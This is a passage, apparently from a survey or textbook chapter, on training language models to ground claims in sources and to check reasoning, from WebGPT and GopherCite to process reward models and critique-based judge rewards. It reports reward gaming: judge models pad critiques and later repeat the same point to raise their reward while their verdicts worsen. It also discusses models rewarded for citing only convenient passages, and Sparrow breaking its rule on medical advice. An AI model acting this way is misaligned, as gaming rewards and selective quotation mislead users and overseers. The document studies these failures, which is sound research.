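The workers' queries and rewrites became targets for supervised fine-tuning. Given a conversation and a draft reply, the model learned to write the query a worker would have written. When also given a search result, it learned to write either another query or the corrected reply. In one example, the draft stated that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, whose career ended before her first solo exhibitions. The trained model searched for the two names, found no evidence of influence, and replaced the claim with a sourced one about her work in Japanese flower arrangement.

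Other crowdworkers then judged replies to 784 test conversations. They could trace 73.2 per cent of the replies that made claims about the outside world to known sources, and 65 per cent of the replies that needed a link had one. The link figure is a weaker measure than citation recall because it measures whether the model gave its source, not whether each claim has support. People using the same search tools still did much better than the model. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that grounding an answer in known sources does not guarantee its accuracy, though it lets readers judge the sources.

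WebGPT, which OpenAI had presented a month earlier, added human judgments of finished answers. It was a version of GPT-3 that could search, follow links and save quotations in a text-only web browser before writing an answer. OpenAI first trained it to imitate about 6,000 recorded sessions of people answering questions with the same browser. Workers then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers with references. They were told to rate how trustworthy the references were, mark how well each claim was supported, and then choose the more useful answer. They did not have to do any research of their own.

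Each comparison took a worker ten minutes on average, but Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the final choice, without the reasons for it, and treated "much better" the same as "better". When they trained it to predict some of the workers' other ratings too, its accuracy on the choices did not improve significantly.

The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time. They preferred its answers, with the references removed, to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69 per cent of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around popular misconceptions, 75 per cent of its answers were true, and 54 per cent were both true and informative. Some of its failures came from poor sources, including an answer that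 the power of thought could make a wish come true.

DeepMind's GopherCite, the 280-billion-parameter system that produced the answer about firemen, trained directly on judgments of support. Its software forced every quotation to match the source word for word, so the model could not invent a passage. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, then chose between two answers. Menick and colleagues took training data only from raters whose choices agreed with the researchers' own about 85 per cent of the time or more. They fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 answers that raters had found both plausible and supported, then trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs by minimising

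$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{supported and plausible}}\big).$$

The reward model therefore had to predict both which answer raters would prefer and whether they would judge an answer supported. It guided reinforcement learning and picked the best of several answers at the end. Raters found the best versions' answers plausible and supported on 80 per cent of 115 short factual questions and 67 per cent of 121 questions that needed an explanation. On the short questions, answers and passages chosen by people reached 83.5 per cent.

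GopherCite could also abstain without further training. It returned "I don't know" when the reward model's score for an answer fell below a threshold. When the threshold was set so that it attempted 70 per cent of the questions, the share of attempted answers that were plausible and supported rose above 90 per cent on the short questions and above 80 per cent on the others.

Training a model to abstain by itself requires a suitable reward, and a score for accuracy alone encourages guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The older o4-mini declined only 1 per cent of the questions, answering 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent, and was right on 22 per cent and wrong on 26 per cent. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes out ahead despite making almost three times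 as many errors. OpenAI recommends penalising confident errors more heavily than abstentions. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and an abstention earns 0, then answering pays only when the chance of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 3$, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

GopherCite's answers were often supported by a source without being true. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3 per cent of one version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4 per cent truthful. This was partly because the model had to back its answers with quotations. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. A true answer would have been hard to back with a quotation, because hardly any pages state that the drink doesn't give people wings.

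Sparrow, DeepMind's next system, also had to decide when to show a source. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had raters choose among four replies at each point in a conversation, two with evidence from a web search and two without. Before choosing, raters indicated whether the model should search. They also judged whether each reply was plausible and whether each piece of evidence supported the reply it came with. The researchers trained a reward model on the raters' choices and also trained it to predict whether replies with evidence were supported and plausible. They used its scores in reinforcement learning and to help select the final reply from eight candidates.

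Raters judged 78 per cent of Sparrow's replies with evidence to be supported and plausible, and its decisions about when to show evidence matched theirs about 90 per cent of the time. On the same 121 questions, Sparrow scored 54 per cent and GopherCite 59 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error, so the 78 per cent does not mean that Sparrow cited better than GopherCite.

Because an answer can be supported by its source and still be false, some of the researchers also checked 100 of Sparrow's conversations against outside sources. They rated around 80 per cent of its answers true or mostly true. The people in those conversations were asking ordinary factual questions, and Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that anyone looking for errors could find them fairly easily.

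### Rewards from judge models

Human checking is too slow for the amount of text that models now write during training. The main training run in *DEEPRUBRIC* produced 71,680 research reports. WebGPT's workers spent ten minutes on a comparison. If people had spent that long on each report, they would have needed about 12,000 hours to judge them all.

The cheapest substitute is to ask questions with known answers and reward only the final answer, but a model can reach the right answer by luck or by ignoring half the question. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, add a reward for the evidence along the way. Suppose the question is which engineer, born in a town with a naval shipyard, designed a bridge that opened in the same year as the capital's first tram line. A language model first splits the question into separate statements about the engineer, the town and the bridge,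 whose names the answer must supply. These statements form a *rubric*, a list of criteria for marking an answer. A judge model then applies three tests to each statement:

1. The answer must name everything that the statement leaves unnamed.
2. The pages that the answer cites must support the completed statement.
3. Other supported statements must connect it to the final answer. A sourced fact about a shipyard earns nothing unless the answer also shows that the engineer came from that town.

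The rubric reward $R_r$ is the share of statements that pass all three tests. It enters the full reward as

$$R = (1-\alpha)R_o + \alpha R_o \hat{R}_r,$$

where $R_o$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\hat{R}_r$ is $R_r$ divided by the highest value among the model's attempts at the same question, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. A correct answer with half as many supported statements as the best attempt earns 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations.

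Zhang and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of questions the smaller model answered correctly on four tests of difficult web research.

| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Full method | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Full method without the naming test | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
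| Full method without the connection test | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| Rubric credit for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

The last row is evidence against giving credit for a good citation when the answer is false, because doing so produced worse results than ignoring citations altogether. Zhang and colleagues explain that correct attempts are rare early in training, so a well-cited wrong answer can score above the average for its question, and training then reinforces it. A developer might avoid this by introducing the credit later, but the experiment did not test that.

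The scores in the table measure correct answers. The researchers also counted how many statements passed the three tests on a set of BrowseComp questions that all the versions solved. Before reinforcement learning, the larger model had an average of 4.5 out of 10.1 statements pass. Training on final answers alone lowered that average slightly, to 4.0, while training with the rubric reward raised it to 5.2. Even the best version fully backed only about half of what the questions asked it to establish.

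Research reports on open questions have no final answer to check. *DEEPRUBRIC* deals with this by collecting the evidence before writing the question. A language model takes a topic, divides it into narrower questions, and keeps those that it can answer from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. The result is an *evidence tree* of about 55 questions, each with its documents. Working upwards from the narrowest ones, a model then writes a single research question and about seven criteria for a good report. Some criteria require particular facts, and others require comparison or inference. The reward for a report is

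$$R = 0.5R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2R_{\text{format}} + 0.2R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1R_{\text{search}}.$$

$R_{\text{rubric}}$ averages a judge model's marks on the criteria, weighted by importance. $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards the expected layout, and $R_{\text{search}}$ rewards up to six searches or other tool calls. Citation recall and precision determine 60 per cent of $R_{\text{cite}}$, and the rest depends on factors such as the number and spacing of citations. Only 12 per cent of the total reward therefore depends directly on whether the cited passages support the report's claims. The factual criteria carry more weight, but the judge checks them against the documents in the tree, regardless of which sources the report cites.

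Even so, reinforcement learning improved an 8-billion-parameter model's citations. On a test of questions about scientific literature, citation precision rose from 83.9 to 91.5 per cent and recall from 61.4 to 72.2 per cent. The model averaged 68.3 over three research benchmarks, about the same as the 68.2 of DR Tulu, an earlier model of the same size. Reinforcement learning took 750 hours of processor time for the newer model, compared with 9,700 for DR Tulu.

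The evidence tree accounts for part of the gain. In shorter training runs with the same questions, criteria from the tree led to an average score of 67.1. The average was 64.8 when a model wrote the criteria from the question alone, and 63.3 when it searched for documents first. Without a final revision of the questions and criteria by another model, the average was 65.6. The researchers also planted three to five false names, dates or other details in copies of 750 reports. Under the tree's criteria, the original outscored the corrupted copy in all but 46 of the 750 pairs (93.9 per cent), compared with 86.8 per cent of pairs under criteria written after a search.

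### What people still decide

People now judge much less often whether a source supports a claim. *DEEPRUBRIC*, for example, built 9,064 training examples without manual annotation by experts. But people still set the standard, because they choose the weights in the reward, the documents the model may search and the instructions that define support for a judge model. Zhang and colleagues also checked their judge by hand on 164 statements and agreed with 95.1 per cent of its verdicts, but the statements came from only ten answers, too few to reveal rare kinds of error.

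The instructions can weaken the standard without anyone noticing. GopherCite's raters had to reject an answer unless the evidence backed all of it. The citation judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* may call a sentence "fully supported" if the passage backs most of its content, and "partially supported" if a small part of it contradicts the passage. Suppose a report describes the bridge as a steel structure by the city's chief engineer that opened in 1921, and cites a page that confirms everything except the date, which it gives as 1912. The judge can give this sentence a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1. The reward combines them as

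$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67,$$

so the sentence keeps two thirds of the credit despite having the date wrong. The judge also scores precision once for each claim instead of once for each citation, which means that an irrelevant citation next to a good one may cost nothing.

### Convenient passages

Training a model to find support for its claims can reward it for selecting only passages that agree with them. Nakano and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, which rewarded references that raters would find convincing, even if those references misrepresented the evidence as a whole. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that several other teams have failed to replicate. A rater who sees only a quotation from the study has no reason to reject it. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT, which usually accepted a question's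 assumptions. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

Both teams suggested *debate*, in which a second model looks for evidence against a claim, but neither tested it. In the replication example, the opponent could show the judge the failed attempts. Debate might also help with claims that no short quotation can support, such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher". A judge could accept that claim if the opponent failed to find a counterexample. This would work only if the opponent searched well and the judge could weigh conflicting passages.

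The reward that Zhang and colleagues tested partly addresses selective quotation, because the model gets no reward for a convenient passage that leads to a wrong answer. But the reward requires questions with one known answer, and selective quotation does the most harm on questions that lack one. The judge also reads only material from the pages that the answer cites, so the citation score would not fall if the model opened a page with contrary evidence and left it out.

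*DEEPRUBRIC* offers more protection on open questions because it fixes the criteria before the model writes. The instructions for building the tree call for alternatives, risks and failures, so a report that omits an unfavourable finding can lose marks. But if the tree is one-sided, the criteria will be too. The experiments measured the quality of reports and their citations, not how often the trained model left out contrary evidence. The objection therefore still applies to contested questions, because a score based only on a claim and its cited passage cannot detect what the writer omitted.

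### Reliable sources

None of these rewards has a separate term for how reliable a source is. WebGPT's workers rated sources' trustworthiness, but for most of the project they had to do so only one time in ten, and the ratings could affect training only by influencing a worker's final choice. GopherCite used whatever pages Google Search returned. Menick and colleagues considered a list of approved sources but rejected it because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every subject. Glaese and colleagues, who had not blocked forums, suspect that Sparrow kept breaking its rule against giving medical advice partly because its searches often returned convincing support for such advice.

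The 2026 methods affect reliability only indirectly. A reward for correct final answers should discourage a model from using pages that mislead it, at least on questions with known answers. *DEEPRUBRIC* avoids most unreliable pages during training by limiting searches to Wikipedia and scientific papers. This gave its model little practice in telling bad sources from good ones before it was tested with live web search.

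## Training a model to check reasoning with human critiques

An answer can cite a good source for every fact and still draw a conclusion that does not follow from them. The third bridge user objected to reasoning of this kind. The answer argued in three steps:

1. The bridge opened in 1912.
2. No bridge built in the next decade was longer.
3. So it was the country's longest when it opened.

If step 3 happens to be true, checking the final answer will not reveal that the step doesn't follow from the first two. Developers can ask people for three kinds of judgment on such an argument.

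| Signal | A person's judgment of the bridge argument | Effect of training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the final result | "Correct" | Reinforces all three steps |
| Label on each step | "Correct", "correct", "incorrect" | Discourages step 3 but gives no reason |
| Written critique | "Step 3 ignores older bridges, and one of them could have been longer" | Can teach what is missing, if the method uses the words |

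Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much of a critique they keep, from the whole critique to a single number, with step labels in between. Step labels are easier to turn into a reward than full critiques, and researchers have tested them more thoroughly.

### Human labels on each step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of label on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a solution by DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Cleaning left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then used each to choose among 96 solutions to every test problem. Human raters also checked the steps of solutions that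 reached the right answer.

| Training | Wrong final answers (%) | Right answers with a bad step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitation, plus a reward model trained on final answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation, plus a reward model trained on step labels | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as imitating people did, but far more of those answers came from reasoning with a bad step. Adding a reward model reduced both wrong answers and bad steps behind right ones, and training that model on step labels rather than final answers made little difference. Surprisingly, the predictions of the reward model trained on final answers agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific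 to the dataset.

The raters also disagreed a good deal, even about school arithmetic. In the last row of the table, both raters found a bad step in 0.5 per cent of the solutions, and at least one rater found one in 6.5 per cent. The gap between 4.4 and 3.5 is small by comparison.

Which errors annotators mark in a step depends on their instructions. Uesato and colleagues defined a major mistake as "a step where the information expressed is incorrect", or one that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. An annotator who took this definition literally could accept step 3 of the bridge argument, because its statement is true.

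In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a stricter rule, under which a step also had to be reasonable and easy to verify, so Step 3 would fail. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to harder mathematics problems, with labellers stopping at the first bad step in each solution. Before joining, labellers had to match the researchers' judgments on at least 75 per cent of 30 test problems.

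A reward model learned to predict the probability $p_i$ that each step was correct, and scored a whole solution by multiplying them:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

If the three bridge steps received 0.98, 0.95 and 0.2, the argument would score about 0.19, so one bad inference can give a solution a low score even when its other steps are sound.

This reward model chose among many solutions by a version of GPT-4, and its choice had the right answer for 78.2 per cent of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote among the solutions. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both,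 with the large reward model supplying the labels instead of people. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fact that step labels show where a solution went wrong. A reward model given only a bad mark for the whole solution has to infer where the error is.

All these scores count right final answers, so they do not measure whether the steps behind those answers were sound. The training data also contained few cases like the bridge, where a right answer rested on a bad step, because the researchers mainly showed labellers convincing solutions with wrong final answers. They did this to get the most from the labellers' time, and in a simulation it made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

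### Step labels without people

Because having people label each step is expensive, many developers use *Monte Carlo estimation* instead. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and a program checks the final answers. Under a common rule, the step counts as correct if any completion reaches the right answer.

These labels can mark sound steps as wrong and faulty steps as correct. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the errors to the completing model, which can make a mistake after a sound step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which the model later corrects a mistake and the faulty step is labeled correct. In the bridge argument, the model would not need to correct anything, because the conclusion is already true. Any completion that kept that conclusion would match the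 answer key, so step 3 would be labeled correct.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared human and automatic labels. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, on a judge model's labels and on Monte Carlo labels. In one test, each reward model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there was none. This test was scored by F1, the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. In the other test, each model picked the best of eight solutions and was scored on how many of its picks had the right final answer.

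| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first bad step (F1) | Right answers from the best of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

Human labels produced the best checker of reasoning with less than a third of the data, but that checker was the worst of the three at picking right answers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues explain that the solutions often reached the right answer through flawed steps. A reward model that detects the flaw gives such a solution a lower score, which counts as a mistake on the best-of-eight test. A developer who looked only at final answers would have chosen the worst checker of reasoning, although the differences on that test are small. A simple majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2 per cent.

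The researchers also tested reward models on solutions that had the right answer but contained a bad step. The model trained on human labels found the bad step in 38 per cent of these solutions, averaged over four sets of problems. A model trained on an older set of Monte Carlo labels found it in 4 per cent.

Carefully filtered automatic labels outperformed human labels, although models learned more from each human-labelled example. The team kept only examples in which the judge model and Monte Carlo estimation agreed about where the error was. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on these examples found 54 per cent of the bad steps in solutions with right answers, and its F1 on the full test was 73.5.

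More recent checks suggest that the quality of automatic labels varies with the kind of step. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), people reviewed 450 automatic labels and corrected 46, about 10 per cent. *PRO-Step* (2026), a method for models that answer questions by searching, reports that human labels on 50 attempts matched a judge model's 84 per cent of the time. When a frontier model audited the judge's labels, the two agreed closely on final answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82), moderately on searches (0.52) and only slightly more than chance on reasoning steps (0.12). Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit, but they are what critiques like the third bridge user's address.

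Even a formal proof checker doesn't settle every case. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates proofs into the language Lean and labels each step by whether Lean accepts it. In one example, a mathematically sound step was labeled wrong because the translation named a theorem in a form that Lean's library did not accept. The method also flags any step that lacks a justification, while a standard benchmark does so only when the gap affects the validity of the solution. Someone still has to choose between these conventions, and the choice determines how a reward treats a true but unjustified claim.

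### Critics that find more flaws and invent more

A critique can give the reason for a judgment, which a step label leaves out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques, mainly of summaries that focus on one topic in a text. Their dataset covered over 6,000 topics and summaries from more than 2,000 passages. Some topics did not appear in the passage, and the correct summary for those was empty.

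CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, learned from people's ratings of critiques. A rater may struggle to verify an obscure claim about a program or to notice a serious bug that the critique omits. Because this can make the ratings unreliable, the OpenAI team planted bugs in the programs.

1. Contractors added subtle bugs to code by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
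2. The same contractors ranked three model-written critiques of the code alongside their own description of the bugs.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT against it.

Knowing about the bugs helped the contractors agree with one another. Critics trained only on code without planted bugs performed much worse.

Contractors also wrote critiques for comparison. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For mistakes that ChatGPT made itself, raters preferred the model-written critiques 63 per cent of the time. Models also caught more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and partly because some did not know the relevant software libraries.

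The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed 24 per cent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which it reported a problem. About three quarters of its reports did not reveal a serious fault.

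More comments raise the chance of catching a real bug, but also of inventing one or complaining about trifles. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. CriticGPT writes many candidate critiques, and a search picks the one with the highest value of

$$r + wn,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $w$ is a weight that the developer sets. Suppose a short critique scores 3.0 with two comments and a long one scores 2.4 with five. With $w = 0.1$, the short critique wins by 3.2 to 2.9. With $w = 0.3$, the long one wins by 3.9 to 3.6.

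People can filter out some of CriticGPT's invented problems. Contractors who edited its comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques contained fewer false or petty complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than unaided contractors' critiques did.

McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would produce the best training data. Testing this would require collecting data and training separately for each setting, which they considered too expensive. They also assumed, without testing it, that raters who catch more bugs will produce a better model. This assumption could fail if a critic has consistent biases and the raters it helps adopt them.

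### Rewarding the reasons behind a verdict

Many judge models now write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. Training usually rewards only the verdict, which encourages guessing because there are only two options. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe a judge model comparing two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model correctly preferred the first answer, but it praised that answer's structure and called both factually correct. A human critic had preferred the first answer because the second contained historical errors.

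The researchers compared models' critiques with human ones to see how often this happens. They counted the critique as flawed in 26 per cent of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent from a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. They found such mismatches very rare on a set of mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely. But the rate depends on the problems and the model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found flawed steps behind a substantial share of right answers, especially on harder mathematics.

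Wang and colleagues therefore added a process reward for the critique. Apart from a penalty of −1 for output in the wrong format, the full reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right,} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the critique's key points overlap sufficiently with a human's, and 0 otherwise. To measure the overlap, GPT-5 mini counts $h$ key points in the human critique, $g$ in the model's and $m$ matches between them. A match must make the same point about the same answer. Precision is $m/g$, recall is $m/h$, and their harmonic mean is

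$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{h+g}.$$

The bonus requires an F1 above 0.5.

Suppose answer A about the bridge uses the faulty argument, and answer B compares the bridge with older ones. A human prefers B because A ignores older bridges and because B gives a source for every length. A judge model also prefers B, but its critique contains only the first reason. That one key point matches one of the human's two, so precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3. The judge receives the bonus. Other critiques would score as follows.

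| The judge model's critique | Verdict | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ignores older bridges | B | 0.67 | 1 + λ |
| A ignores older bridges, and B has a clearer layout | B | 0.50 | 1 |
| A misstates the length of a later bridge (true, but the human missed it) | B | 0 | 1 |
| A ignores older bridges, but is more readable | A | – | 0 |

The second critique identifies the decisive flaw but just misses the bonus if GPT-5 mini counts the layout as a key point. GPT-5 mini is instructed to ignore minor points, so the score depends heavily on what it considers minor. Under a separate rule, if the human critique names a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake, that error counts as the human's only key point. A critique that finds the error but adds two other key points then gets an F1 of exactly 0.5 and no bonus.

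The critique in the last row earns no reward, even though it identifies the flaw. Wang and colleagues got worse results when critiques with the wrong verdict could earn a bonus. Research agents similarly got worse when wrong answers could earn credit for their sources.

The models also exploited the reward. When it depended only on recall, they wrote long lists of complaints, which were more likely to include the human's. F1 discourages this because every extra key point lowers precision. After longer training, however, the models began to repeat the same point over and over, which raised the process reward while verdicts got worse. GPT-5 mini now gives no credit to critiques that repeat themselves.

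### Extending the reward to data without critiques

Most preference datasets have no written critiques. Wang and colleagues had 36,255 comparisons with them and about 128,000 without. To cover the rest, they trained an auxiliary reward model, MetaRM, to predict the full reward from the question, the two answers and the judge model's critique. It never sees a human critique when it makes a prediction. On data without human critiques, a right verdict earns

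$$1 + \max(0, \hat{R} - 1),$$

where $\hat{R}$ is MetaRM's prediction. A prediction of 1.3 gives a reward of 1.3, and a prediction of 0.8 gives 1. A wrong verdict still earns 0.

The judge model's critiques change as it learns, so Wang and colleagues updated MetaRM at every training step, using new critiques that they could compare with human ones. For the same reason, Ye and Benton updated their stand-in for an expert. When Wang and colleagues left MetaRM fixed, its accuracy gradually fell and the judge model improved less.

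To test MetaRM, the researchers withheld the human critiques for half of one dataset. Using MetaRM for that half worked about as well as using human critiques throughout. Rewarding only verdicts in that half, while keeping the process reward in the other, worked worse than not using the critiques at all. They attribute this to conflicting rewards. Because both halves came from the same dataset, the test does not show how well MetaRM handles unfamiliar material.

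The main experiment tested verdicts on seven benchmarks covering general chat, creative writing, safety and other subjects. The table shows average accuracy for versions with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63.4 |
| Bonus even when the verdict is wrong | 62.8 |
| No process reward | 61.6 |
| RRM (earlier judge model) | 58.9 |
| RM-R1 (earlier judge model) | 57.6 |

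Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8 for the full method, but its seven scores average 63.4. The process reward therefore adds about 1.9 points, rather than the 3.2 calculated from the reported average. It improved accuracy on every benchmark. The full method's lead over RRM and RM-R1 is larger, but the version without a process reward also beats them, so part of that lead must come from something else. With 32 billion parameters, the full method averaged 73.0 per cent, compared with 70.4 for RM-R1 and 74.6 for GPT-5, which had no special training for the task.

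Another experiment tested whether the critiques were useful, since accurate verdicts do not prove that they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro edited answers, making only the changes specified in the critiques. On a coding test, 82.3 per cent of the edited programs were correct when the critiques came from a judge trained only on verdicts, compared with 87.2 per cent when they came from the full method. On mathematics, the gain was smaller, from 67.0 to 68.4 per cent. Successful edits are closer than accurate verdicts to what a user would want from a critique, though a strong editor might fix some errors that a critique only hints at.

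### Valid points that the human missed

The process reward depends on whether a person noticed what matters. Wang and colleagues chose their measure of overlap after testing alternatives on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand as right or wrong. With GPT-5 mini as grader, overlap of key points matched their labels in 42 cases, or 86 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 73 and 93 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the labels in 45 cases but costs more than seven times as much.

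The finding that 26 per cent of Gemini's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques is based on the same measure. Some of those critiques may have contained a good point that the human missed.

A judge model that makes a valid point the human missed keeps the reward for its verdict and loses only the bonus. Reinforcement learning can turn that lost bonus into a penalty, because it compares each attempt with others on the same question. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and seven of eight attempts repeat the human's point, earning 2 each. If the eighth instead correctly reports a misstated length, it earns 1, which is below the average of 1.875, so training makes it less likely. If people regularly overlook the same kind of flaw, the model learns to overlook it too.

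The human critiques are short, which makes omissions likely. They come from a dataset that *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces. More than 6,400 annotators compared pairs of answers on science, programming, general questions and tasks in 13 languages other than English. They explained each choice in one or two sentences of 10 to 50 words, and the judge models presumably learned from these explanations. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and programming annotators needed work experience. All annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

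Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. The remaining judgments agree very closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, partly because of this filtering. For a companion dataset, described in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the same team inspected early judgments and concluded that a lone dissenter was usually mistaken. That may be true on average, but the filtering could also discard the judgment of the only annotator who remembered the older bridges.

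The companion dataset has longer critiques, of two to ten sentences, for 81,642 answers. Longer critiques could cover more of an answer's faults, but they would take each annotator more work. A developer could also use a judge model to check any point that the human did not raise. But when GPT-5 mini judged the 49 critiques without a human critique for comparison, it agreed with the researchers' labels only 49 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 73 per cent of the time. Planting flaws, as McAleese and colleagues did, provides a full list of the planted flaws, but a person would still have to confirm any others.

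## Fact-check requests from the public, in ChatGPT and on X

Companies also collect challenges from the public, who far outnumber paid annotators. OpenAI and X (formerly Twitter) both do this on a large scale. The table shows what each kind of contribution changes.

| System | What people contribute | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flagged conversations | Reports of factual errors | Nothing in the model; OpenAI tests later models on them |
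| Community Notes on X | Requests, notes and ratings | Whether one post carries a note |
| Collaborative notes on X | Ratings and criticism of a draft by a language model | The text of one note |
| Reinforcement learning from community feedback (a proposal) | Ratings of many notes | The weights of the model that writes notes |

On X, people usually ask for a fact-check of something another person wrote. The request itself doesn't challenge a model's answer, but if a language model writes the fact-check, people who dispute it are challenging the model's answer.

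### Errors that ChatGPT users flag

OpenAI keeps conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error, removes identifying details and tests newer models on them. In May 2026, the company announced a new default model for ChatGPT in *GPT‑5.5 Instant*. It reported that the model made 37.3 per cent fewer inaccurate claims than the previous default, GPT-5.3 Instant, on especially challenging conversations of this kind. The announcement did not explain how OpenAI had built this set of conversations.

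OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August report on two newer models, gives more detail. A language model with web access looks for factual errors in each answer. OpenAI then calculates the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one error. A user's mistaken flag has limited effect here. If a user wrongly flags the bridge's correct opening date, 1912, as an error, that conversation could end up in the test, but the grader should still accept 1912 if it finds good sources.

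A set like this can make a new model look more accurate than it is. Suppose an older and a newer model each get 10 of the same 100 questions wrong, and 6 of those errors are on the same questions. Users of the older model flag its 10 errors. The newer model gets only 6 of the flagged questions wrong, so it appears to have cut errors by 40 per cent, although the two models are equally accurate over all 100 questions. The newer model's other four errors are on questions that nobody flagged. The effect should be weaker if the flags came from models older than both of those being compared, but OpenAI says only that they came from "prior models".

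The August results suggest this is not the main reason for the gains. OpenAI compared the new models, Sol and Luna, with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Fewer errors, GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer errors, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users had flagged | About 60% | About 30% |
| Typical conversations that rely heavily on facts | About 60% | About 30% |
| Difficult medical, legal and financial questions | About 60% | Over 60% |

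OpenAI did not choose the second set from earlier failures. If the flagged conversations had strongly favoured the new models, the gains on them should have been larger than on the typical conversations. But the same kind of grader marked all three sets, so a systematic error in its judgments could affect every row.

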